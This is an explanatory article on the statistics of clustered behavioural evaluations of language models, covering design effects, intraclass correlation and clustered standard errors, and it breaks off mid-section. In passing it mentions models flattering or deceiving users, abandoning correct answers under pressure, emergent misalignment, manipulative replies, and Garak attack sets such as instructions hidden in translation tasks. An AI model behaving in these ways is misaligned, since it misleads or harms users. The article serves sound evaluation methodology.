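# Clustered Designs in AI Evaluation: Prompts, Conversations, Models and the Sample Sizes Each Level Needs

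## What are the levels of a behavioural evaluation?

A behavioural evaluation of a language model measures how often the model does something, such as flattering a user, deceiving one or helping with a harmful request. Evaluators send the model messages, score its replies and report a rate. Usually, several replies come from the same conversation and many conversations come from the same model. Replies with a common source tend to resemble one another, and statisticians call a group of them a cluster. The standard formulas for error bars and significance tests assume that observations are independent, so on clustered data they usually give error bars that are too narrow. Most of the tools for handling this problem come from survey research, medicine and animal experiments, where researchers met it long ago.

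A hypothetical evaluation with assumed figures illustrates the levels. It tests whether six models give up a correct answer when the user presses them. Each model has 50 conversations of its own, and each conversation has 8 prompts, where a prompt is one user message that the model answers. Each prompt gets one reply, which is the smallest unit scored. A reply scores 1 if the model gives up the correct answer and 0 if it does not. There are 6 × 50 × 8 = 2,400 replies in total, and the overall rate of giving up is 30%.

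A score that can only be 0 or 1 has variance p(1 − p), where p is the rate of 1s, here 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The example assumes that 5% of this variance (0.0105) comes from differences between models, since some give way more readily than others. Another 20% (0.042) comes from differences between conversations with the same model, since some topics and some users are harder to resist. The remaining 75% (0.1575) comes from differences between prompts within a conversation and from the random draws a model makes when it generates text. These three parts are called the variance components. With only one reply per prompt, the evaluator can't tell a difficult prompt from an unlucky draw. Separating the two requires repeats, which are new replies drawn for the same prompt with the same conversation history.

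### From the standard error to power

The standard error measures how far an estimate would typically differ from the true value if someone repeated the whole study many times. This requires a true value that extends beyond the particular questions used. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) defines one by treating an evaluation's questions as random draws from an unseen, infinitely large population of possible questions. For a yes/no score on n independent questions, the standard error is then √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the proportion scored "yes". With 400 unrelated prompts, one reply to each and a rate of 20%, the standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8/400) = 0.02, or 2 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 16.1% to 23.9%.

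Clustered observations carry less information than independent ones, and how much less depends on the intraclass correlation (ICC). The ICC is the share of the total variance that lies between clusters, and it equals the correlation between two observations from the same cluster. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, gives an example with two rats and ten measurements on each. The variance between the rats is 83.3 and the variance within them is 16.6, so the ICC is 83.3/(83.3 + 16.6) = 0.83. If the ICC were 0, two measurements on one rat would be no more alike than measurements on two different rats, and if it were 1, they would be identical and the second would add no information.

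The design effect, which comes from Leslie Kish's work on survey sampling, is the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of an estimate, compared with the same number of independent observations. For the mean of clusters that each hold m observations, with an ICC of ρ, it equals 1 + (m − 1)ρ. A reading test with 20 passages, 5 questions on each passage and an ICC of 0.25 has a design effect of 1 + 4 × 0.25 = 2. The variance of its mean score is therefore twice what 100 independent questions would give, and the standard error is √2, or about 1.4, times as large.

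The effective sample size is the number of observations divided by the design effect. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports ICCs between 0.50 and 0.93 for ten ratings of the same item by the same model on *VerifyBench*, a benchmark on which language models acted as graders. At an ICC of 0.50, the ten ratings are equivalent to 10/(1 + 9 × 0.50) ≈ 1.8 independent ones, and at 0.93 to barely more than one. More ratings of the same item would add little, because the effective size of a single cluster can never exceed 1/ρ, which is two at an ICC of 0.50. These figures are for grading, where a model would be expected to give consistent answers, and replies given under pressure from a user may well agree less.

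Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size. Suppose two models each answer 200 unrelated prompts, and their true rates of misbehaviour are 15% and 25%. The standard error of the difference is √(0.15 × 0.85/200 + 0.25 × 0.75/200) ≈ 0.04, or 4 points. At the usual 5% level, an observed difference is significant if it exceeds 1.96 × 4 = 7.8 points. The true difference of 10 points is about half a standard error above that threshold, so the test detects it about 71% of the time.

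The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a design detects with the chosen power. For 80% power at the 5% level, it is 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors, or 11.2 points here, where the standard error is 4 points. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results, supports similar planning by computing how many items a study needs to detect a given gap at 80% power. If the 200 prompts had been clustered in groups with a design effect of 2, the standard error would rise to 5.7 points and the minimum detectable effect to about 16.

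### Which unit counts

All these formulas contain a count, and it is often hard to decide what to count. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, separates three units. The unit of observation is a single reply to a single item in a single session. The experimental unit is the smallest entity that the researcher samples or manipulates independently, so it depends on the study. It is the model in a comparison of several models, the prompt condition in a study of prompt wording within one model, and the session when someone runs the same test repeatedly to check its reliability. The unit of analysis is the level at which the researcher draws the inference, and it can differ from the unit of observation. For example, if a researcher averages 20 runs of each model into one mean, the unit of analysis is the model, although each mean summarises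 20 observations.

In the invented evaluation, the unit of observation is the reply, and there are 2,400. For a statement about one of the six models, the sample is that model's 50 conversations, because the evaluator started each one afresh. For a statement about language models in general, the sample is the six models. An analyst who first averages the 8 replies in each conversation works with 300 values in all. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites work by the econometrician Alberto Abadie and colleagues for the point that clustering depends on how researchers sampled the units and assigned the treatments, so a correlation between replies is not enough to settle whether to account for clusters.

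Counting the wrong unit is called pseudoreplication. The ecologist Stuart Hurlbert defined the term in the 1980s, and Lazic describes it as confusing the number of data points with the number of independent samples. In Lazic's example, ten rats in two groups are each tested on three consecutive days. A researcher who enters all 30 results into a t-test gets 28 degrees of freedom (roughly, the number of independent pieces of information left for estimating the noise) and a p-value of 0.045. But there are only ten rats, so the test should have 8 degrees of freedom, which gives p = 0.069 for the same t-value. This correction is still incomplete, because the standard error used to calculate the t-value treats each rat's three results as if they came from three different rats. For a comparison of two groups with ten observations each and an ICC of 0.30 inside the groups, Lazic gives a false-positive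 rate of 37% instead of the intended 5%.

Researchers who have looked for this error have found it often. In *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?*, Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018) examined 200 papers on animals whose parents had received a treatment. They judged that 22% replicated the right unit, 46% committed pseudoreplication and 32% gave too little information to tell. For language models, Schessl (2026), in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, surveyed about 30 papers that compute statistics over the turns of multi-turn conversations and found that 26 made no correction for the dependence between turns. This survey is small and the work of one researcher, but it covers the kind of data discussed here.

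Some designs have flaws that no analysis can fix. Lazic and colleagues imagine someone who wants to know whether male mice have heavier brains than female mice, and who weighs one brain of each sex five times. This produces ten data points, but no statistical model can extract a sex difference from them because there is only one mouse of each sex. A comparison between one model trained with a new safety method and one trained without it has the same problem. Thousands of replies can establish that these two models differ, but not that the method caused the difference, because there is only one training run with the method and one without it.

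### Three layouts

The levels of an evaluation can be nested or crossed. Conversations are nested in models when each conversation belongs to only one model. Scenarios, the scripts or situations that start conversations, are crossed with models when the evaluation uses the same ones for every model. Most behavioural evaluations follow one of three layouts.

| Layout | What the models share | How the replies group |
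|---|---|---|
| Single prompts with repeats | The prompts | Repeats within prompts |
| The same scripted conversations for every model (crossed) | The scenarios, including every user message | Replies within conversations, with one conversation for each pairing of model and scenario |
| Conversations generated afresh for each model (nested) | At most a starting instruction | Replies within conversations, conversations within models |

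*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) uses the first layout. Nadaf studies why training a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it misbehave on unrelated questions. Each version of the model gave 50 replies to each of 8 standard questions, 400 in total. Nadaf treats the question as the unit of inference because replies to the same question are correlated, so the sample size on this set is 8. More replies to the same 8 questions would not show how the model behaves on other questions. Nadaf notes that Betley and colleagues, who discovered the effect, saw misaligned answers in 20% of samples on 8 selected questions but in 6% on a broader set of 48.

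*AMEL* (2026) comes close to a crossed layout. It studies how the messages that accumulate in a conversation shift a model's judgements, using the same 63 test items across several models. It analyses 8,387 scores, each summarising ten calls to a model. That is about 133 scores per item, with an ICC of 0.066 at the item level. Because the clusters are so large, even this small ICC gives a design effect of 1 + 132 × 0.066 ≈ 9.7, which makes the 8,387 scores equivalent to roughly 870 independent ones. *AMEL* reports that this sample can detect an effect of about 0.10 standard deviations with 80% power, at a significance threshold 22 times stricter than the usual 5%. The standard formula gives about 0.13 at that threshold, and 0.10 only at the usual one. The observed effect, 0.17, is larger than both.

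Each conversation belongs to one model, even when a script fixes every user message and all the models share it. As Schessl points out, a model's reply at any turn depends on the whole conversation up to that point, which includes the model's own earlier replies. Suppose the second message of a script reads "I think that is wrong, please check again." One model may receive it after answering in a single word, and another after writing a page of reasoning. By the eighth prompt, the two conversations may have little in common except the user's messages.

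The score of a reply in this layout therefore has five parts:

score = overall rate + model + scenario + this model's conversation on this scenario + remainder

Subtracting one model's score from another's on the same scenario cancels the overall rate and the scenario part, which is why Miller recommends paired differences whenever two models answer the same questions. The conversation part remains, and it combines a model's lasting tendency to do badly on this scenario with the chance turns of that one conversation. Only running the same script several times with the same model can separate the two. An evaluator can also write the model's earlier replies into the script and score only its final reply. Every model then answers the same prompt with the same history, but that history contains things the model might never have written.

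In the third layout, nobody fixes the user's messages in advance. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool in which one language model reads a description of a behaviour, devises scenarios that might bring it out, and then simulates the user and any software tools in conversations with the tested model. A judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10. The paper reports three suites of 100 conversations for each of four behaviours and each of 16 models. Two runs can produce different scenarios, and the simulated user adapts to what the tested model writes, so a conversation with one model has no exact counterpart with another. Bloom can hold the wording constant across models, but only in single-turn tests. The invented evaluation uses this layout, since each model has its own 50 conversations.

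Nested conversations can also be grouped by scenario, which is easy to miss. With Bloom's diversity setting at 0.2, a suite of 50 conversations is built from ten distinct scenarios and four altered versions of each. The conversations therefore form ten clusters of five, and it would be a mistake to count them as 50 independent conversations.

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) sits between the second and third layouts. An auditor model receives a seed instruction, which briefly describes a situation to set up, and improvises the conversation from it. All 14 tested models faced the same 111 seeds, so the seeds are crossed with the models, but the auditor wrote every conversation afresh. Five different auditors ran each seed and five judges scored each transcript, so the 111 starting situations produced 555 transcripts and 2,775 scores per model. *AuditBench* (2026) applied a similar scheme with 106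 seeds and three trials of each, or about 318 transcripts per model. Each trial is a new conversation rather than a new reply to the same history, so the trials are not repeats in the sense used above.

Petri's auditor can also roll a conversation back and try another approach, so one transcript can contain several branches that share an opening. These branches form a further cluster within the conversation. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) switched rollbacks off to simplify measurement, so each transcript had a single branch. One of its experiments also supplemented 12 seeds with 12 rephrased versions. This makes the results less dependent on particular wording, but a seed and its paraphrase describe the same situation, so the number of independent situations is still closer to 12 than to 24.

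## How much precision is lost when prompts come in groups?

The design effect 1 + (m − 1)ρ is convenient for planning, but it assumes that all clusters have the same size and the same internal correlation. Miller gives a formula that needs neither assumption because it is computed directly from the scores. It follows from the rule for the variance of a sum.

### The clustered standard error

The variance of a sum is the sum of the individual variances plus twice the covariance of each pair. A mean is a sum divided by n, so its variance is that total divided by n². If all n scores are independent, every covariance is zero and the variance of the mean is σ²/n. If the clusters are independent but the scores within them are not, the covariances within each cluster remain.

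To estimate these covariances, the analyst takes the distance of each score from the overall mean, s − s̄, and multiplies the distances of two scores from the same cluster. The product is positive when both scores lie on the same side of the mean and negative when they lie on opposite sides. Miller's formula adds up the products:

SE(clustered) = √[ SE(naive)² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) ]

The sum runs over every ordered pair of different scores in the same cluster, and the naive standard error is the usual one for independent scores. The formula requires no assumption about the distribution of the scores. According to *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026), it also holds when some passages have nearly redundant questions and others do not.

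Suppose eight replies come from four conversations of two, and half of the replies score 1 and half score 0. The mean is 0.5, each score differs from it by +0.5 or −0.5, and the naive variance of the mean is 0.25/8 ≈ 0.031, which gives a standard error of 0.18. If the conversations score (1, 1), (1, 1), (0, 0) and (0, 0), the product of the two differences in each conversation is +0.25. Counting each pair in both orders, as the formula does, adds 8 × 0.25/64 ≈ 0.031 to the variance. This doubles the variance and raises the standard error to 0.25, the same as for four independent observations, because the replies within each conversation are perfectly correlated.

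If the same eight scores are arranged as (1, 1), (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), two conversations contribute positive products, the other two contribute negative ones, and the total is zero. The standard error stays at 0.18, as it does whenever scores within clusters are uncorrelated. As the correlation goes from zero to perfect, the clustered standard error of a mean goes from 1 to √m times the naive one, when clusters have m scores each. It can also be smaller than the naive one. If every conversation scored (1, 0), all four would have the same average and the formula would give a standard error of zero.

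*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) tests behaviour in conversations that each contain three answers. Its main tables treat those answers as independent. Recalculating the standard errors by conversation increased most of the ones for mirroring, the extent to which answers follow the user. With three answers per conversation, the standard error of a simple mean could grow by a factor of at most √3, about 1.7.

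### Three benchmarks with grouped questions

Miller applied the formula to results from Anthropic's models on three capability benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H are reading tests with several questions on each passage. MGSM has school mathematics problems, each translated into several languages. The design effects and ICCs below are derived from Miller's ratios between the two standard errors. The design effect is the square of this ratio.

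| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Questions per cluster | Clustered / naive standard error | Design effect | Implied ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 16.4 | 3.05 | 9.3 | 0.54 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 10 | 1.88 | 3.5 | 0.28 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 3.3 | 1.10 | 1.2 | 0.09 |

The ratios are real measurements, but the question and cluster counts come from another of Miller's tables, whose caption describes its models and numbers as fictional. The implied ICCs are therefore only a rough guide.

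The three ratios differ because cluster size and the correlation within clusters both differ. If each dataset kept its own ICC, the ratio would be about 1.5 for RACE-H with as many questions per passage as DROP, and about the same for DROP with as few as RACE-H. DROP's ratio reaches 3 because it has both large clusters and a high ICC, and the design effect depends on the product of the two.

It is a little surprising that scores on ten translations of one problem are less correlated than scores on the questions about one DROP passage, possibly because a model can solve a problem in English and fail on it in a language it handles less well. The ICC for DROP is also probably too high, because its passages have unequal numbers of questions. A passage with many questions contributes disproportionately many pairs to the sum, which raises the design effect even when the correlation is the same.

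A 95% interval that ignores clustering would contain the true score about 93% of the time on RACE-H, 70% on MGSM and only 48% on DROP. DROP has nearly three times as many questions as RACE-H, but they carry about as much information as 1,030 independent questions, while those in RACE-H carry about as much as 2,900. Miller concludes that the confidence intervals for reading comprehension in the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models are probably too narrow, and recommends that evaluators report the number of clusters next to the number of questions.

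### One model in the invented evaluation

The same calculation applies to a single model in the invented evaluation, with its 50 conversations of 8 prompts. With only one model, the between-model variance (0.0105) drops out. This leaves a variance of 0.042 between conversations and 0.1575 within them, or 0.1995 in total. The ICC within the model is 0.042/0.1995 = 0.21.

The design effect is 1 + 7 × 0.21 = 2.47, so the 400 replies give about as much precision as 162 independent ones. The naive standard error is √(0.1995/400), or 2.2 percentage points. Multiplying it by √2.47 gives the correct value of 3.5 points. The 95% interval should extend 6.9 points on each side instead of 4.4. The narrower interval would contain the true rate only about 79% of the time.

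The variance components give the same result more directly:

0.042/50 + 0.1575/400 = 0.00084 + 0.00039 = 0.00123

The square root of the variance, 0.00123, is again 3.5 points. About two thirds of the variance comes from having only 50 conversations.

*Who Gets Named* (2026), a behavioural test of which individuals language models name in their answers, reports an ICC of 0.258 between replies to the same prompt, close to the assumed 0.21. With 20 replies per prompt, the design effect is 5.90, so 2,400 replies give about the same precision as 407 independent ones. The loss is much larger than in the invented evaluation, mainly because each prompt has 20 replies instead of 8.

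Putting an effective sample size into a formula for independent yes/no results gives only a first-order approximation, according to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), which deals with tests that try to provoke harmful behaviour. The paper says it is better to use a beta-binomial model, in which the rate of misbehaviour varies from cluster to cluster.

### Repeated tasks and unrepeated prompts

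Repeated runs of the same prompt can produce very large design effects. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (Lamberti, 2026) tested whether language models edit code better when a reviewer's comments quote the lines they refer to. This is a capability experiment, but its structure is also common in behavioural work. Seven models each did 36 programming tasks 13 times with quoted lines and 13 times with a plain list of the same changes, which gave 36 × 13 = 468 pairs of results per model.

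Lamberti calculated from a pilot of 42 pairs that the study needed 55 pairs per model to detect a difference in partial-credit scores and 92 to detect a difference in fully correct solutions. The calculation treated the pairs as independent, but the 13 differences measured on the same task tended to be similar. Their ICC ranged from 0.11 to 0.95, depending on the model and the outcome, and the design effects ranged from 2.4 to 12.4. The study used 468 pairs, far more than the calculation required, but for the length of Claude Sonnet's answers they gave only about as much information as 45 independent pairs. For the correctness of one local model, qwen3-coder, they gave about as much as 38, barely more than the number of tasks.

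The repeats added so little because, in 82% of the combinations of model, task and feedback format, the model solved the task in every run or in none. A fourteenth run would almost certainly have given the same result in those cases.

Lamberti therefore replaced the original analysis with one that averages the 13 runs and uses one difference per task. The planned power does not apply to this analysis, because nobody had calculated whether 36 tasks were enough. From the observed variation, Lamberti estimates that the design could detect differences in correctness of 3 to 21 percentage points, depending on the model. The main findings held because the effects were large. Quoted lines raised the share of correct runs by 9 to 31 points in four of the five local models. The design could easily have missed smaller effects, and repeating each task more times would have helped little.

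Misbehaviour can also concentrate in a few prompts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* discusses the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. For one of these prompts, about half of the sampled responses were judged this way. That rate was clearly higher than the rate for most other prompts, so responses to the same prompt were correlated. The card does not give the total number of harmful responses, so a reader cannot work out how often a user would receive one.

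At the other extreme, clustering by prompt barely changed the standard errors for human votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter a prompt, see replies from two models and vote for the better one. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) compared ordinary standard errors with ones clustered by prompt. The median ratio between them was 1.000, and in 99% of cases it was below 1.001.

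Clustering made no difference here because users almost never voted on the same prompt. Among pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes, more than 99.9% of the clusters contained a single vote, and only one contained two. With one vote per cluster (m = 1), the design effect is 1 regardless of the ICC. The result therefore does not show that votes on the same prompt would be independent, and it does not apply to evaluations that reuse prompts. Lee also clustered only by prompt, so these ratios would not reflect any similarity between votes by the same user.

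Lee's calculations also show that a tiny correlation can matter in a very large cluster. Detecting a win rate of 55% with 90% power takes 1,051 independent votes. If all votes belonged to one cluster with an ICC of 0.0001, the number would rise to 1,174. With an ICC of 0.001, no number of votes would be enough, because the cluster could never provide more information than 1/0.001 = 1,000 independent votes.

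### Choosing the groups

Most evaluation data can be grouped in several ways, such as by conversation, scenario, topic, language or date. Scores will often be correlated within many of these groups, so the choice of which to cluster on has to depend on how the data were sampled and how treatments were assigned. This rule comes from Abadie and colleagues' *When should you adjust standard errors for clustering?*, which Miller also cites. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) similarly advises clustering on the unit of randomisation, such as the passage of text in a reading test.

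A standard error estimates how much a result would vary if the whole study were repeated. Suppose an evaluation has 40 questions on each of ten subjects, and the evaluator wants the average score on exactly those ten. Scores are likely to be correlated within subjects because some subjects are harder than others. However, each repetition would cover the same ten subjects with new questions, so differences between subjects would not make the average vary. With an ICC of 0.05, clustering by subject would multiply the variance by 1 + 39 × 0.05 = 2.95 and needlessly make the standard error 1.7 times as large.

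The answer changes if the evaluator drew the ten subjects at random from a list of 200 and wants to make a claim about the whole list. Repeating the evaluation would then use different subjects, and the average would depend on which ones were drawn. Clustering by subject would be right, although ten clusters are few.

The unit to cluster on also depends on how the treatment is assigned. Suppose an evaluator tests whether instructing a model to stand by correct answers makes it less likely to abandon them. If the evaluator randomly decides whether to include the instruction in each conversation, the unit is the conversation, but if one random decision covers all conversations based on the same scenario, the unit is the scenario. With assignment by scenario, a few easy scenarios could all receive the instruction by chance, which would make the instruction appear to help.

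Two comparisons in the same data can therefore need different groupings. In *Who Gets Named*, each prompt is in only one language, so comparing languages means comparing different sets of prompts, and the paper widens its standard errors to account for this. Comparisons between models do not need wider standard errors, because every model received the same prompts and a prompt's difficulty affects both models being compared.

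*Who Gets Named* also shows a subtler mistake in comparing different sets of prompts, which is to calculate the ICC from both sets together. This counts the difference between the sets as variation between prompts, so a large true effect makes the data look more clustered than they are. For one comparison involving language in Vilnius, the design effect was 5.35 when calculated from both sets together and 3.83 when calculated within each set.

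When sampled groups contain smaller groups, the analyst should usually cluster on the larger ones. In the Bloom example from the previous section, 50 conversations came from ten scenarios. Clustering by scenario also accounts for correlation within conversations, because Miller's formula includes every pair of replies from the same scenario, and so every pair from the same conversation.

### Groups without labels

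All of this requires the evaluator to know which prompts belong together. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* points out that benchmark prompts often come from a modest number of templates and families of paraphrases, so the number of prompts overstates how much information they provide. Lamberti's 36 tasks have a mild form of this problem, because they came from a common set of templates and only 26 of the 129 comments that quoted code had distinct wording. The effective number of tasks may therefore be somewhat lower than even 36.

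In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025) try to recover such groups from the text of the prompts. They first turn each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. In all 15 datasets they examined, the embeddings were more clustered than evenly scattered points would be. This is weak evidence on its own, since few sets of real questions would be evenly scattered, and similar prompts do not necessarily produce correlated scores.

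Their statistical model therefore uses the scores as well, to determine how far to merge the prompts. It draws a possible number of clusters from a wide distribution centred on about half the number of prompts, and a standard algorithm then merges the prompts with the most similar wording until that many clusters remain. The model assumes that all prompts in a cluster have the same success rate. It averages the results over 10,000 draws, giving more weight to groupings that fit the observed successes well.

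Llewellyn and colleagues tested this on four sets of attacks, each with 36 to 64 prompts, from Garak, a tool that scans language models for security weaknesses. One set was designed to make a model print control codes that can disrupt a computer terminal, and another hid an instruction inside a translation task. They ran each set 25 times on two small models, Pythia-2.8B and Mamba-2.8B. Adding clusters to the analysis reduced the average error in predicting results on held-out prompts by 4% to 73%. Treating all prompts as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

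Llewellyn and colleagues used human labels to spread each group of related prompts across the training and test data. This favoured the method, because the held-out prompts usually had close relatives among the training prompts. The results are therefore weaker evidence of how the method would perform on completely new kinds of attack.

The method also changes the estimated rate, because every cluster counts equally. A family of thirty paraphrases has the same influence as a single unusual prompt. On the control-code attacks, the ordinary success rates were 31% against Mamba and 21% against Pythia. After the correction, they were 26% and 24%. With groups labelled by people, they were 20% and 23%, which reversed the order of the two models. Equal weights may suit an evaluator who wants the success rate over distinct kinds of attack, but they would be wrong for one who wants the rate over prompts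 as users send them.

For Mamba on the control-code attacks, the ordinary 95% interval ran from 22% to 40%, and the corrected one only from 24% to 28%. Correcting for clustering normally widens an interval. This one narrowed probably because the statistical model averages over the clusters in the benchmark without treating them as a sample from a larger population. More runs of the same prompts would keep narrowing its interval, even if the benchmark contained only a handful of distinct attacks. The interval describes uncertainty about these attacks, whereas Miller's clustered standard error is meant to cover new ones too.

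Llewellyn and colleagues suggest extending the method to conversations by combining the embeddings of all the turns, but they have not tested this. Evaluators who generate their own prompts can more simply record the template or scenario behind each prompt and use it as the cluster label.

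## How dependent are the prompts of one conversation?

Evaluators always know which replies belong to the same conversation, but it is harder to predict how similar those replies will be, because similarity can have two causes. Some conversations are more difficult for the model throughout, perhaps because the topic is obscure or the user is stubborn. Earlier replies can also affect later ones, since the model's input for each reply includes the conversation so far. A model that has just abandoned one correct answer may be more likely to abandon the next. This carry-over is a form of serial dependence, and it may fade as the conversation continues.

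### Stable differences and carry-over

If conversations differ only in a stable way, the covariance between any two replies from the same conversation equals the variance between conversations. For one model in the invented evaluation, the first reply has a correlation of 0.21 with both the second and the eighth.

The simplest model of carry-over is the first-order autoregressive process. Each score's distance from the average equals a fixed fraction φ of the previous score's distance, plus new random noise. If a model gives way 30% of the time overall, φ = 0.5 means it gives way 65% of the time right after giving way and 15% of the time right after holding firm. φ is also the correlation between neighbouring turns (the lag-1 correlation), and turns that are k apart have a correlation of φᵏ. With φ = 0.5, the correlation is 0.5 between neighbouring turns, 0.25 between turns two apart and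 0.125 between turns three apart. It is below 0.01 between the first and eighth turns.

A conversation can have both kinds of dependence. If a share ρ of the variance is stable and carry-over acts on the rest, then

correlation between turns k apart = ρ + (1 − ρ)φᵏ

With ρ = 0.21 and φ = 0.5, the correlation is about 0.6 between neighbouring turns and 0.22 between the first and eighth. As turns get further apart, it falls towards 0.21 rather than zero.

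For carry-over alone, a common rule puts the effective number of turns at n(1 − φ)/(1 + φ). With 8 turns and φ = 0.5, this is 8 × 0.5/1.5 = 2.7. The rule holds only for long series. A series of n turns contains n − k pairs that are k apart, so the exact design effect for its mean is

1 + 2 × Σ (1 − k/n)φᵏ, summed over k from 1 to n − 1

For 8 turns this comes to 2.50, which gives 3.2 effective turns. The rule is too pessimistic because it assumes every turn has endless neighbours on both sides, while turns near the start or end of a conversation have fewer. With 50 turns, the rule gives 16.7 effective turns, close to the exact formula's 17.1.

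By coincidence, the stable differences in the invented evaluation also leave 8/2.47 = 3.2 effective replies per conversation. The two kinds of dependence have the same effect at this length, but not in longer conversations:

| Replies per conversation | Effective replies, stable differences only (ρ = 0.21) | Effective replies, carry-over only (φ = 0.5) | Effective replies, both |
|---|---|---|---|
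| 8 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| 16 | 3.9 | 5.8 | 2.9 |
| 40 | 4.4 | 13.8 | 3.7 |

An evaluator who averages the correlation over all pairs of replies in 8-prompt conversations would get about 0.21 in either of the first two cases. Extending the conversations to 40 prompts would add a lot of information if the cause was carry-over, but very little if it was stable differences. The clustered standard error of a finished evaluation doesn't depend on the cause, because Miller's formula sums over every pair of replies in a conversation, whatever the pattern of their correlations.

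### Telling the two apart

One way to separate repetition within a conversation from differences between conversations is to shuffle the scores inside each conversation. This keeps the conversation's average but destroys the order, so any clumping that disappears must have depended on the order. Suppose a conversation scores 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0. Neighbouring scores agree in 6 of the 7 pairs. In a random order, 3 of 7 would agree on average, and only 2 of the 70 possible orders reach 6. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), which examines how real users scrutinise language models' replies, uses such shuffles for this purpose and also compares the longest unbroken run of scrutiny with the runs that shuffling produces.

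A trend that all conversations share can also cause clumping. If the later prompts of a script press harder, the 1s will gather near the end even if no reply affects the next. The evaluator should therefore first subtract the average score at each position. Such trends occur, at least in capability tests. Neergaard, Qiu and Chersoni (2026), in *Is Length Really A Liability?*, tested three models on the yes/no questions of the BoolQ dataset and found that conversation length affected accuracy, in ways that differed between models.

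*Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often models present themselves as human-like over five turns. In all four categories of such behaviour, a reply that showed it was more likely to be followed by further human-like behaviour in the next reply. This could be carry-over between turns, but stable differences between conversations would produce the same pattern. Suppose half of all conversations have a rate of 10% per turn and half have a rate of 50%, with no influence between turns. The behaviour then follows an earlier instance 43% of the time and follows its absence only 24% of the time, because a conversation that has already shown the behaviour is more likely to be one with the higher rate.

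For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the instances first appeared after the first turn. That is a good reason to run more than one turn, but it does not show that the behaviours become more likely as a conversation goes on. If a behaviour had a constant 10% chance of occurring in each turn, it would first appear after turn one in 76% of the five-turn dialogues that contain it.

### Schessl's measurements

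Schessl measured the lag-1 correlation in 202 conversations between five German-speaking users and four services: ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Claude. The conversations contained 11,639 turn pairs (a user message and the reply) in total, with 11 to 507 in each conversation. Schessl computed 66 metrics over these pairs and tested which were associated with manipulative replies and two related labels. Claude Opus 4.6 assigned the labels.

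Across types of metric, the average lag-1 correlation ranged from 0.057 for the distance in meaning between one turn and the next to 0.928 for running totals. By the large-sample rule, the 11,639 pairs are equivalent to 10,394 independent ones at the low end and 435 at the high end. Much of this range comes from how the metrics are defined. A running total contains all earlier values, so neighbouring totals would be nearly equal even if the turns themselves were independent. For a classifier that judges each message separately, which is closer to a typical behavioural score, Schessl predicts a lag-1 correlation between 0.3 and 0.6 but did not measure it.

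Schessl first tested every combination of metric and label as if all turn pairs were independent, with an adjustment for the number of tests. This produced 81 significant associations. Each then had to pass two stricter tests. One replaced the number of turn pairs with the effective number from the rule. The other was a bootstrap over whole conversations, which works as follows:

1. Draw 202 conversations at random from the 202 available, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
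2. Pool all the turns of the drawn conversations and compute the correlation between metric and label.
3. Repeat this 2,000 times and check how often the correlation falls on each side of zero.

The bootstrap resamples whole conversations with their turns in the original order, so it preserves both stable differences between conversations and any form of carry-over between turns. It doesn't need an estimate of φ, but it becomes unreliable with few conversations. Of the 81 associations, 47 passed both tests and 34 (42%) failed at least one.

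To check whether the correction picked out the right associations, Schessl had set aside 50 of the conversations. Of the associations found in the other 152, 44 survived correction and 30 did not. In the held-out set, 25 of the 44 that survived replicated (57%), compared with 9 of the 30 that did not survive (30%).

An association that fails the correction may still be real, since 30% of the failed ones replicated and chance alone would produce about 5%. Associations that survive almost any stricter test should replicate more often, because stricter tests keep the ones with the strongest evidence. The gap between the two rates is also less certain than it would be if the associations were independent, because those within each group involve overlapping metrics and the same 50 conversations.

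### Problems with the correction

The users in this study are also clusters. One person's conversations share a writing style, favourite topics and habits of arguing. Resampling conversations from the same five people cannot show how the results would vary with other people. For a claim about users in general, the sample size is five, regardless of the number of turns. Schessl acknowledges that the inflation rate is specific to this corpus.

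The effective sample size also omits stable differences between conversations, because Schessl calculated the lag-1 correlation within each conversation and then averaged the results. The 10,394 effective pairs for the least correlated metric could therefore be far too many for estimating its average. With about 58 pairs per conversation, an ICC of only 0.05 between turns would produce a design effect of 3.8. The bootstrap accounts for these differences.

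A more serious problem is that n(1 − φ)/(1 + φ) is a rule for the mean of one series, while Schessl tests the correlation between two series, a metric and a label. If both follow the autoregressive pattern, with lag-1 correlations φ₁ and φ₂, the appropriate rule is approximately

n(1 − φ₁φ₂)/(1 + φ₁φ₂)

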